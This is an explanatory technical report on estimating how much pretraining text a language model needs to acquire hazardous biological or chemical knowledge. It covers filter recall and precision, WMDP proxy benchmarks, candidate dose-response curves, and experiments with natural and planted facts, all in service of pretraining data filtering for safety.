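# Estimating how much pretraining exposure a model needs to acquire a hazardous capability

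## The question and the concepts it needs

Pretraining exposure is the amount of text on a given subject that a language model processes during its initial training. It matters for safety because some public text could help a person make a biological or chemical weapon, and a model trained without that text may be unable to pass it on. No filter removes all of it. Suppose a developer assembles a corpus of 500 million web documents, 100,000 of them hazardous, and runs a filter that catches 99% of the hazardous ones, leaving 1,000. The developer needs to know whether a model trained on those 1,000 will know about as little as one trained on none, or about as much as one trained on all 100,000. The developer can't tell from the filter's catch rate alone, because the answer depends on how quickly a model's ability grows with the amount of relevant text, which has to be measured by experiment.

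### How a model learns from text

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are mostly pieces of text longer than a single character and no longer than a word. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* (2026) lecture describes one common way to make them, which starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair. The model's parameters, often billions of them, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output.

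Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of setting those numbers. As Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in the text. The training algorithm looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next, and adjusts the parameters to raise it. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a passage of T tokens is

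$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t)$$

where the term inside the sum is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct next token. A correct token with a probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one with a probability of 1% adds about 4.6, so confident mistakes cost the most. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of this average. A low loss on virology papers means that the model predicts virology papers well, which is one sign that it has learned some virology.

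A fact appears in pretraining data only as a string of tokens. Each time the string occurs, training shifts the model's parameters slightly to make it more probable, rather than storing the fact as a separate entry. The next batch of text then shifts the parameters again for unrelated reasons. Dolma, one of the open corpora that Jurafsky and Martin describe, contains three trillion tokens. A sentence that occurs once in a corpus that size has very little influence, which raises the question of how many times it must occur before a model can reproduce what it conveys.

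### What a filter catches and what it leaves

A filter typically scores each document for how hazardous it looks and removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score an entire corpus this way at the AI developer Anthropic. Scoring every document takes a lot of compute, so O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, first ran a keyword search that needed less compute, then gave their classifier only the documents that contained two or more terms from a list.

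Two fractions describe how well a filter works. Recall is the fraction of the hazardous text that it catches. Precision is the fraction of what it removes that is in fact hazardous. For the imaginary corpus above, with plausible figures for the filter's mistakes, the count looks like this:

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous documents | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
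| Harmless documents | 901,000 | 498,999,000 | 499,900,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 499,000,000 | 500,000,000 |

Recall is 99,000 out of 100,000, or 99%. Precision is only 99,000 out of 1,000,000, or 9.9%, even though the filter wrongly discards fewer than one in 500 harmless documents. Harmless documents outnumber hazardous ones by about 5,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more wrong removals than correct ones.

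A developer can raise a filter's recall at the expense of precision by lowering its threshold, so that it removes more hazardous documents but also more harmless ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) recommends this trade when the classifier is poor. The harmless documents lost are mainly on subjects close to the hazardous one. For example, a filter against bioweapons text is far more likely to remove a paper on vaccines than a recipe for soup. The forget domain is the subject that the filter should keep the model from learning, and the retain domain is everything else.

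The thousand hazardous documents in the "keeps" column are the residual. Terms from toxicology help in reasoning about their effect. An exposure is one occurrence, during training, of text that conveys a given fact, style or step of a skill. If the developer trains on the corpus twice, one document supplies two exposures. The dose is the amount of relevant text that a model trains on. The response is the measured effect of the dose, such as accuracy on a test, loss on text from the forget domain, or how often the model shows a behaviour. Even a model that trained on no relevant text produces some response, called the background response.

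Dose can be measured in documents, in tokens, or as a share of the corpus, and these measures do not always change together. If every document has 1,000 tokens, the residual here is 1,000 documents, or a million tokens, or about two tokens in every million of the corpus. If the corpus were ten times larger, with the same mixture of text and the same filter, the residual would grow to 10,000 documents but its share of the corpus would stay the same. Whether training on the larger corpus is more dangerous depends on whether the count or the share governs learning, and knowing the filter's recall is not enough to tell.

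Recall also averages over documents, while a would-be attacker needs particular facts. If a fact appears in 300 of the 100,000 hazardous documents, a filter with 99% recall that misses documents at random would let through about three copies. But filters miss text in languages that the classifier handles badly, in unusual formats, or in jargon absent from its training examples. If all 300 copies share one of these features, most of them could get through even though the filter's overall recall is still 99%.

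### Facts, styles and skills

The definition of an exposure covers facts, styles and skills because a model can acquire all three from text, and there is no reason to assume that each takes the same amount of exposure. A fact is a specific association, such as the melting point of gallium. A style or behaviour is a manner of responding that can show up on any subject, such as rudeness, rhyme or a habit of refusing. A skill is a procedure that works on cases the model has never seen, such as long division or finding the fault in a failed experiment. A model cannot learn a fact that the corpus neither contains nor implies, but it can pick up much of a skill from examples in neighbouring subjects.

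A hazardous capability is the ability to give real help with causing severe harm, and it combines facts with skills. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, a notice about safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4, describes the concern as assistance with long, end-to-end weapons workflows beyond what people can already do without language models. Facts about a pathogen are not enough for such a workflow, because someone also has to choose among methods, put the steps in order and work out what went wrong when a step fails. Some of the relevant expertise is tacit, meaning practical knowledge that people usually gain only through laboratory work, although Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems can now supply certain kinds of it.

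This has two consequences for filtering, and they pull in opposite directions. The first favours the filter. Suppose a task needs ten facts, and the model has each of them with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest. It then has all ten about 35% of the time. Cut the probability for each fact to 50%, and it has all ten about once in a thousand tries. A modest loss of knowledge could therefore wreck a long procedure. (The calculation is too kind to the filter, since related facts tend to arrive in the same documents and a determined user can look up the one that is missing.)

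The second, worse consequence is that a filter against hazardous documents mostly withholds facts. Models learn planning and troubleshooting skills from a huge body of ordinary science, engineering and medicine that the developer wants to keep, so even a filter that caught every hazardous document would leave those skills largely intact.

### Why researchers measure a stand-in

Almost nobody can run, let alone publish, the most direct experiment, which would train models on different amounts of weapons text and test which of them could help build a weapon. Bengio and colleagues point out that such work may breach national security law or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and that sharing the results may itself be harmful. Researchers therefore measure a proxy, a safer substitute for the hazardous capability. The proxy may be a laboratory task of similar difficulty, such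 as culturing low-risk bacteria, or a test of knowledge closely related to the dangerous kind.

The most common proxy in filtering research is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, had academics and technical consultants write questions about the precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge, and left out whatever their experts flagged as sensitive. The topics range from the history of biological weapons to viral vectors, which gene therapy also uses. The full benchmark now has 3,668 questions, according to Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, part of a UK government suite of AI tests. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, report 1,273 questions in the biology part. The model picks one of four options for each question, and its score is the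 percentage it gets right.

Guessing earns 25%, and subtracting this background response makes scores easier to interpret. If a model knows the answers to a fraction *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, its score is *k* + 0.25(1 − *k*), so a score of 40% corresponds to knowing a fifth of the answers. Chen and colleagues also subtract the background when they compare models, dividing the filtered model's margin over 25% by the unfiltered model's margin. If the unfiltered model scores 55% and the filtered one 40%, the filtered model has half as much measurable knowledge, although its raw score is only 15 points lower.

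Random guessing on WMDP-Bio's 1,273 questions scores 25% on average, with a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so a score of 27% is no evidence of knowledge. A model can also beat 25% without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so a score in the thirties or forties may reflect test-taking tricks as much as knowledge of virology. In response, they made two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only 868 questions, after dropping those that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions, hides the list of options, and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

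Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score, near 25%, probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence of steps. Ho and Berg agree, but they complain that many of the questions resemble a science quiz more than laboratory work. Li and colleagues kept 122 questions private because they were too sensitive to publish. The two models they tried scored about as well on those as on the public ones, which gives some support for using the test as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. However, a small or badly trained model can also score 25% because it cannot handle multiple-choice questions at all, so a low score is informative only if an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data does well.

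### Three shapes the curve could take

The developer's question is about the shape of the curve relating response to dose. Three simple shapes lead to very different advice.

The response might stay at background until the dose reaches a threshold, then rise. For a single fact, the threshold frequency is how often the fact must appear in the training data for a model of a given size to learn it to a stated accuracy. If the curve has this shape, a safe residual exists, and a filter is sufficient if it brings the dose below the threshold. Extra recall would then remove more harmless text without improving safety. A filter that leaves the dose above the threshold may have no benefit.

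The response might instead increase linearly from zero dose, with each hazardous document adding the same small amount of ability. Removing any one document then helps as much as removing any other, but no remaining amount is completely safe. The developer has to decide how much added ability is tolerable.

The third candidate is an S-curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off, so that more text adds almost nothing. A test score could follow such a curve even if every fact had a sharp threshold, because the score averages over many facts, some common in the corpus and some rare. The plateau is a danger for developers because, if the unfiltered corpus contains far more hazardous text than a model needs, a filter can remove most of it and leave the capability almost unchanged.

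The table below applies the three shapes to the 100,000 hazardous documents. Each percentage is the share of the unfiltered model's response above background that remains. The threshold is a step at 500 documents. The S-curve follows the formula *d*² / (*d*² + 1,000²), where *d* is the number of documents left, and reaches half its maximum at 1,000 documents. All these settings are invented for illustration.

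| Recall | Documents left | Threshold | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 10,000 | 100% | 10% | 99% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 50% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 0% | 0.1% | 1% |

The same 99% filter is useless in one column, excellent in the next and half effective in the last. If the step were at 2,000 documents instead of 500, the filter would be completely effective.

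The shapes are hardest to tell apart at low doses, which are the ones that matter for the decision. Suppose the unfiltered model scores 55% on WMDP-Bio, 30 points above guessing. If the score rises linearly with exposure, a filter that removes 99% of the hazardous data would leave 0.3 points of that margin. The test's standard error is four times as large, so the result would look the same as a threshold. Detecting 0.3 points with reasonable confidence would require more than 80,000 questions. Toxicologists have the same problem with chemicals, and many of them have stopped looking for a dose with no effect. They instead estimate a benchmark dose, the dose at which a fitted curve reaches a small increase over background, chosen in advance.

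## Fact frequency in natural training text

The easiest way to estimate how a model's knowledge of a fact depends on exposure is to take a model whose training corpus is public, count how often each of several thousand facts occurs in that corpus, and then quiz the model on them. Researchers have done this with corpora ranging from Wikipedia to trillions of tokens of web text, and have consistently found that models know common facts far better than rare ones. Accuracy rises by very roughly 10 to 15 percentage points each time the count goes up tenfold. However, the counts are a poor measure of exposure, and common facts differ from rare ones in more than their frequency.

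### How to count a fact

Most of these studies treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. Researchers count co-occurrences, which are places where the subject and object both appear, whether or not the text states the relation, because a search for the sentence "Dante was born in Florence" would miss most of the ways to state that fact. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted documents that contain both the subject and the object. Some later studies use a narrower window, such as a single sentence.

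Co-occurrence counts overestimate exposure, because a page can mention Dante and Florence without saying where he was born. Kandpal and colleagues checked this by reading one counted document for each of 300 trivia questions. A third of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, another 27% had something relevant, and 40% had nothing relevant. A count of 100 documents may therefore represent only about 33 exposures to the fact. Counts of the subject alone or the answer alone are worse still, and had no correlation with accuracy on questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

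Searching for a name can return the wrong passages and miss the right ones. "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team, and a passage about the team may call it only "the Bills" or "they". Entity linking software uses context to match each mention to an entry in a database. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) combined it with Wikipedia's hyperlinks and a program that works out what pronouns refer to. At least 97% of the passages retrieved this way mentioned the right entity, even when the number retrieved was large. That share fell to 84% for searches using the exact official name, which resemble what tools based on n-grams (runs of consecutive tokens) do. It fell to 27% when the searches also included every known alias and ignored capitalization.

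| Method | What it counts | What it misses | What it wrongly includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string or n-gram | A name as written | Aliases, pronouns, translations | Other things with the same name |
| Entity linking | Mentions of one identified entity | Indirect mentions, unless other software resolves them | Mentions that the software assigns to the wrong entity |
| Co-occurrence | Places that name both subject and answer | Text that implies the fact without naming both | Text that names both and says nothing about the fact |
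| Page views | Readers of a Wikipedia article | What the corpus actually contains | Public interest that never became training text |

Page views are popular because they need no access to the corpus, but Gottesman and colleagues found that co-occurrence tracks accuracy more closely.

A model may connect a fact to one of an entity's names and not to another, so even a perfect count of the entity's mentions omits relevant information. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked models the same questions about entities under different names. The open model Pythia-12B correctly answered that David Guetta is a DJ, but answered that Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms, is an actor. In a preliminary test, changing the name changed whether the answer was correct in 23.7% of pairs. The frequency of the particular name and the frequency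 of the entity under all its names both predicted accuracy. Counting or testing under a single name could therefore underestimate both a model's exposure to a fact and its knowledge of it.

### Early measurements

Kandpal and colleagues used entity linking to count the documents relevant to each trivia question in 2.1 terabytes of training text, then compared those counts with models' accuracy. The largest model they tested, BLOOM-176B, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten relevant documents and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. Its accuracy rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. Read literally, this suggests that a filter could remove 99.9% of the documents about a fact and leave the model with almost half its accuracy.

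A literal reading relies on comparing different facts, though, and the rare ones might be harder. Kandpal and colleagues found that human annotators, who had the source text in front of them, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The rare questions are therefore unlikely to have been confusing, but an answer that is easy to find on a page can still be hard to memorise.

Their other test is much stronger. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a web corpus, then trained a second copy after deleting every counted document for 100 questions from each frequency band. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that had originally had many relevant documents. It barely moved on those with few, which the first model had mostly got wrong anyway. So the documents do cause the knowledge. Unfortunately the experiment has only two doses, everything and roughly nothing, while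 a filter's residual lies in between. (It also shows what crude filtering costs: deleting the documents for a few hundred trivia questions took out about 30% of the corpus.)

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied exact copies, which avoided the problem of paraphrase. They took passages that occur between 2 and 900 times in the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public corpus, gave the model the beginning of each passage, and checked whether it reproduced the next 50 tokens word for word. The fraction it reproduced rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of copies, and by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. To check that the models weren't just completing predictable text, they gave the same passages to GPT-2, which had trained on a different corpus. GPT-2 completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for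 a model of similar size that had trained on the Pile.

Two of their other results affect how far to trust a curve like this. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after a prompt of 450, so measured memorisation depends heavily on how hard the tester tries to elicit it. When they repeated the experiment with T5, a family of models that learns by filling in blanks, the smooth relation no longer held. Passages with 138 to 158 copies were more likely to be memorised than passages with 159 to 196, because many in the first group were mainly blank space. The effect of each additional copy therefore depends on how easy the text is to memorise. Reciting a passage also differs from knowing what it conveys, and an attacker needs only that knowledge.

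### Recall as a function of encounters

Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, come closest to writing down a dose-response curve for natural text. They trained eight models, with 172 to 432 million parameters, on about five billion tokens of Wikipedia. They counted the sentences that name both the subject and the object of a fact, and tested the models by having them rank a list of possible answers. They then fitted the probability of a correct answer after *x* counted sentences:

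$$F(x) = 1 - \left(L_0 + \frac{x_0}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}\right)$$

Here *L*₀ is the error rate that no amount of exposure removes, *x*₀ is the additional error rate at zero exposures, and *α* is how quickly a particular model's errors fall with exposure. The fit gave *L*₀ = 0, *x*₀ = 0.88 and values of *α* from 0.084 to 0.120. Every model therefore starts at 12% accuracy with no counted sentences. That accuracy comes from lucky guesses, inference from related facts and sentences that the count missed.

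For the best of the eight models, the formula gives an expected accuracy of 34% at 10 sentences, 49% at 100 and 62% at 1,000. If a filter removed 99% of the sentences about a fact that had 1,000, expected accuracy would drop from 62% to 34%, leaving 44% of the margin over background. If that margin were proportional to the number of sentences, only 1% of it would be left.

But the formula describes common facts badly. The same model got 85% of facts right when they appeared in at least 1,024 sentences, while the formula reaches that accuracy only at about three million sentences. Few facts in the test are that common, so the rare ones dominate the fit, and accuracy probably rises faster for common facts than the formula predicts. Christoph and colleagues also didn't test their smooth function against a step function. They chose it because they reasoned that models make educated guesses from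 related facts, and that a model can answer correctly at one point in training and wrongly later.

Gottesman and colleagues observed that second pattern directly. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on Wikipedia and recorded which entities appeared at each training step. They then tested the largest model every 20,000 steps on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects ranging from famous to obscure. For each interval, they counted how many passages had mentioned both the subject and the answer. The model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared in 1 to 10 passages, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared in more than 1,000. Both learning and forgetting were more common for frequent facts, no doubt partly because the model has to know a fact before it can forget it. Some of the 8% may be guesses, but the result still doesn't fit well with a rule that a model permanently knows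 a fact once it has appeared in a certain number of passages.

These two studies disagree about which facts a larger model learns better. Gottesman and colleagues found that the gains came mainly from facts in 100 or more passages, while Christoph and colleagues found them among facts with 128 sentences or fewer. The difference may come from the tests, because producing an answer unaided takes a stronger memory than ranking a list, so weak knowledge of rare facts would show up only in the ranking test. The ranking test is therefore the more cautious choice for hazardous facts.

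The pattern also holds in larger models. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested the open model OLMo-7B on 1,197 facts in each of 12 languages. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and scored each reference for whether it was real, accurate and relevant. Across the 16 models in their main analysis, the score followed an S-curve in the logarithms of model size and the number of papers on the topic. At the curve's steepest point, the score increased by about 0.12 per tenfold increase in papers. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million papers, and 0.43 on preventing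 school dropout in rural areas, which has 32.

The example shows that a very large model can retain something useful about a subject with a tiny literature, but not that cutting a subject's text by a factor of nearly 40,000 only halves what the model knows about it. Smith and colleagues couldn't see the models' training data, so they used the number of papers as a proxy. A topic with more papers also has more distinct facts to learn, not just more repetitions of each.

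### What else changes with frequency

Common facts are easier to guess. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports how often 215 countries and territories appear in the corpus of OLMo-2, another open model. These counts have a correlation of 0.62 with land area when both are on logarithmic scales. A model that had never learned any country's area could therefore do quite well at picking the larger of two countries by naming the one it had read about more.

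Common facts also tend to appear in more varied and helpful wording. A famous person's birthplace appears in encyclopedias, quizzes and school essays, while an obscure person's may appear on ten websites in the same copied sentence. Gottesman and colleagues looked at facts that each appeared in more than 1,000 passages and found that a larger share of the passages explicitly named both the subject and the answer when the model got the fact right. They did not retrain the model on different wording, so this is a correlation too.

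These errors can bias a limit on hazardous text in either direction. If guessing and varied wording help common facts most, the curve looks steeper than repetition alone would make it. Overcounting makes models look slower to learn than they are. Suppose accuracy starts to rise sharply at 300 counted documents, but only a third of them state the fact. The model needed only 100 exposures, so a developer who allowed 300 real ones would allow three times as many as it needed. Missing aliases and translations makes models look faster to learn than they are, because they have had more exposures than the count shows.

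### Whether a single fact has a threshold

No study of a natural corpus has shown a sharp threshold for a single fact, and this design could hardly reveal one. In a finished corpus each fact has one frequency, and the finished model either gives the right answer or doesn't. To draw a curve, researchers have to pool many facts, and pooling smooths out any steps. If a fact is learned exactly when its count reaches its own threshold *τ*, then the accuracy among facts with count *x* is the share whose threshold is no higher than *x*:

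$$A(x) = \Pr(\tau \le x)$$

Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 10 and 10,000 occurrences. Accuracy is then zero at 10 occurrences, a third at 100, two thirds at 1,000 and 100% at 10,000. Plotted against the logarithm of frequency, accuracy rises in a straight line, as in the real data, even though every fact has a sharp threshold. Smith and colleagues propose a theory of this kind, in which a model recalls an item only if its signal exceeds the interference from everything else the model has stored. They note that their data are consistent with the resulting curve but don't rule out other curves.

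Miscounting would make a sharp threshold look gradual even if the threshold were the same for all facts. If a model needed 100 real exposures to learn each fact, and the share of counted documents that state the fact varied from 1% to 100%, the jump would be spread over counts from 100 to 10,000.

Some studies do report cut-offs, but these cut-offs describe groups of facts. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the frequency that best separates the facts OLMo-7B recalls from those it doesn't. The best cut-off was 12 documents for Spanish, 108 for English and 3,485 for Arabic, although the facts and the model were the same. The English cut-off classified 82% of facts correctly, but assuming that the model knows every fact would do nearly as well, because it answers about 80% of the English questions correctly. In Arabic, the model recalled 209 facts that fell below the cut-off.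 Liu and colleagues attribute such cases mainly to knowledge carried over from English, so a count in one language can miss exposures that matter.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, came closest to finding a threshold. They studied when a model handles a whole relation, such as country to capital, with one simple linear operation on its internal numbers. This happened consistently once the pairs in a relation co-occurred about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. But these are averages over a relation, and they concern how the model stores facts rather than whether it knows them. With a few worked examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of the stars in the test, although the average star and its constellation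 co-occurred only about 21 times. Keeping average co-occurrences below 1,000 would therefore not have prevented the model from learning most of these facts.

To find out whether a fact has a threshold, an experimenter has to change how often it appears and keep everything else the same. Experimenters can do this by planting invented facts in the training data at chosen frequencies. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, planted facts for a different purpose, to measure how much training on a fact in one language helps a model recall it in another. They needed to know the number of exposures in each language, which is often too hard to trace in a real corpus.

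## Facts planted at known frequencies

Researchers plant facts that appear in no existing text, then quiz the trained model on them. For example, Gaber and colleagues planted the fact that a spice called Arqous comes from celery stalks. If the researchers assign the frequencies at random, the facts they plant rarely are, on average, inherently no harder and no worse explained than the ones they plant often. Researchers measure the background response, meaning how the model answers without exposure, by quizzing it on facts they never inserted.

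The number of times a planted fact appears in the training data can differ from the intended number. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained a set of open models for research on memorisation, planting book passages, court records, test questions and invented biographies. Some of the real text might already have been in the corpus, so they searched for it and deleted 7,540 overlapping documents. Gaber and colleagues inserted their sentences at random at a set rate, so the number of exposures varied. Facts with a target of 20 exposures received 20.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 5.

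Estimates of the number of exposures a model needs range from one to more than 3,000. They vary mostly with what the researchers measured, how large the model was, and what else was in the corpus.

### How many exposures make a fact usable

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on nothing but the biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, a university, an employer and a few other details, in wording that varied from one exposure to the next. They measured knowledge in bits. If a detail has *D* equally likely values, and the model's remaining loss on it is *ℓ* bits, then the model has stored this many bits about it:

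$$\log_2 D - \ell$$

Identifying a university drawn at random from a list of 300 takes 8.2 bits of information. A model that assigns the correct university a probability of one half has a loss of 1 bit, so it has stored 7.2 bits.

The models stored at most about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about half that after 100. These limits apply to models with more facts to learn than they can hold, and they don't measure how often any single fact must occur. But they imply that lack of space won't keep hazardous facts out of a model, since at 2 bits per parameter a model with a billion parameters can hold the details of about 40 million people.

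To measure how learning depends on exposure, Gaber and colleagues planted 2,048 invented facts at different rates in the training data of models with 360 million parameters, which trained on about 7.2 billion tokens. Each exposure was a document of about 20 tokens, such as an advertisement or a forum reply, that stated or implied the fact in different wording. They then tested the models with five four-option questions about each fact. In English, accuracy rose from 34% with no exposures to 96%, levelling off near 1,000 exposures. Most of the gain came in the first 300.

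At 20 tokens each, 300 exposures total 6,000 tokens, less than one millionth of the corpus. The hypothetical filter with 99% recall left about two hazardous tokens in every million. That would be plenty for a small model to learn a fact like this one, if enough of the remaining hazardous text stated it.

The curve is logarithmic, steepest at the start, with no sign of a safe range at low doses. But it averages over many facts, so, as with natural text, it could hide a separate threshold for each one. The background also depends on the questions. When Gaber and colleagues replaced the invented names with common human ones, accuracy started at 60% and levelled off at around 87%, so the measurable response was less than half as large. They suspect that text about real people with the same names contaminated the test, or that the generated questions were poor.

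### Competition from the rest of the corpus

A model learns a fact more slowly when the rest of its training text contains many other things to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by devoting seven of every eight training tokens to junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million invented people, most of whom never appeared in training. The remaining eighth described a separate set of invented people, and they measured how much the model stored about those. A model trained with 100 exposures per fact and no junk stored about 20 times as much as one trained with 100 exposures and junk. It also stored 3, 1.5 and 1.3 times as much as models trained with junk and 300, 600 and 1,000 exposures, so even ten times the exposure did not fully make up for the junk.

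The loss depends on the kind of junk. When the seven eighths repeated the biographies of just 1,000 people, the model lost nothing, presumably because it soon learned them and then had little more to gain from them. Labelling the useful data also reduces the loss. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special marker at the start of every useful biography, much as a web address might head every page from Wikipedia, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold. Hazardous documents that all come from one recognisable journal or forum may therefore be easier to learn from than the same number scattered across anonymous pages.

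Random biographies are an extreme kind of junk, because a model can't predict any of their details from the others. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, used real web text instead. They mixed it with biographies of 320,000 invented people and trained models with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. They then tested whether the models could complete sentences about these people exactly, such as by giving the right city of birth. Accuracy stayed near zero when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the mixture, and began to improve steadily only above about 30%. For models with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million invented people, accuracy was near zero when biographies made up 30% of the mixture and 80% when they made up 40%.

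More training barely helped below the ratio at which accuracy jumped. Gu and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens at a ratio of 0.2, and its accuracy was still near zero after it had seen each biography about 3,000 times. The larger model was also near zero at that ratio after about 200 exposures, although about 100 had been enough for 80% accuracy at a ratio of 0.4. They also measured how long the smaller models took to reach 40% accuracy. At a ratio of 0.25, training took more than twice as long as predicted by even an exponential curve fitted to the results at ratios of 0.3 and above.

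Gu and colleagues provide the best evidence so far for a curve with a real threshold. A strict pass-or-fail test can make gradual learning look like a jump, but they saw the same transition in the loss, which is not scored pass-or-fail. They also saw a similar jump in accuracy in models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

The 0.3 mixing ratio at the jump is spread across 320,000 people, so each person's biography accounts for only about one token in a million. A set of 320 biographies would reach the same frequency per person at 0.03% of the corpus, so a developer can't assume that it is safe to leave a corpus 20% hazardous. When Gu and colleagues discarded a random part of the biographies but kept the mixing ratio the same, the remaining people appeared more often and the model memorised more biographies in total. Hazardous text left in a corpus is therefore more dangerous when it repeats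 a few facts than when the same amount of text covers many.

This also makes the results of Gu and colleagues easier to reconcile with those of Gaber and colleagues, whose models learned well from 300 exposures. In the runs that stayed near zero at a ratio of 0.2, each biography appeared about once every 160 million tokens. Gaber and colleagues' 300 exposures were about 24 million tokens apart, in a larger model, and their test only required choosing among four options. By Allen-Zhu and Li's accounting, the 320,000 biographies hold roughly 15 million bits and a model with 70 million parameters could store about 140 million, so lack of space can't explain the near-zero scores. Gu and colleagues instead attribute the jumps to how a model divides its limited capacity between the biographies and the web text.

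Wei and colleagues found a weaker version of the same effect in much larger models. They planted verbatim copies of texts, up to 256 of each, in corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained 8-billion-parameter models on each corpus. On nearly all their tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies in the larger corpus, so a count of exposures means little without the size of the corpus.

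### Traces that appear before recall

A single exposure changes a model measurably, long before the model can answer a question about what it read. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, using the one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The Allen Institute for AI had pretrained this model on four trillion tokens, then trained it on a further 50 billion and published the order of the data. Banaei and colleagues repeated this last stage in the same order, but swapped in documents of their own. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to include. For comparison, they used the institute's released model, which had seen neither document in any pair.

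For each document *d*, they calculated the gain *g*(*d*), which is its average log-probability per token under the new model minus the same figure under the twin. The effect of exposure over *N* pairs is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[g(d_i^{\text{in}}) - g(d_i^{\text{out}})\right]$$

where "in" marks the inserted document and "out" its partner. For the 4,832 pairs of previously unseen documents that went in once, the effect was 0.022 nats per token (a nat is a unit of natural logarithm). In other words, one exposure made the average token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Documents vary so much, however, that a single document's gain is weak evidence. With one cutoff for all sources, set to flag 1% of the documents that had not gone in, a comparison with the twin identified only 3.8% of those that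 had.

The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies, with no threshold, at least up to 32 copies in a model of this size. For scientific papers it was 0.023 nats per token at one copy, 0.080 at four, 0.159 at eight and 0.726 at 32.

A straight line in the log-probability is compatible with a sudden jump in correct answers, because a model that always gives its most probable answer changes that answer only when the right one overtakes the leading wrong one. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 1%, the leading wrong answer stays at 20%, and each exposure adds 0.02 nats to the right one. The model then gives the same wrong answer for about 150 exposures before it switches. (The numbers are only illustrative. Banaei and colleagues did not quiz their model on what the documents said.)

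Wei and colleagues compared several measures of memorisation in one 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage detectably lowered the loss, but a test of verbatim recall like that of Carlini and colleagues, with a 50-token prompt, showed a difference only at 16 copies. After 16 copies of an invented biography, the model could fill in a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy when given the rest of the biography, but did far worse when given only the person's name. Their models could complete a person's random ID code from the preceding text of the biography, but produced a generic statement about the person when prompted with just the name. Wei and colleagues therefore describe all such scores as lower bounds on what a model has memorised.

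Larger models also need fewer copies. After training on 500 billion tokens, the model with 8 billion parameters had a lower loss on a biography that appeared 16 times in its training data than on an unseen one in 90% of comparisons. For the model with 1 billion parameters, the figure was 70% at 16 copies and 93% at 64, so increasing the parameters eightfold had about the same effect as increasing the copies fourfold.

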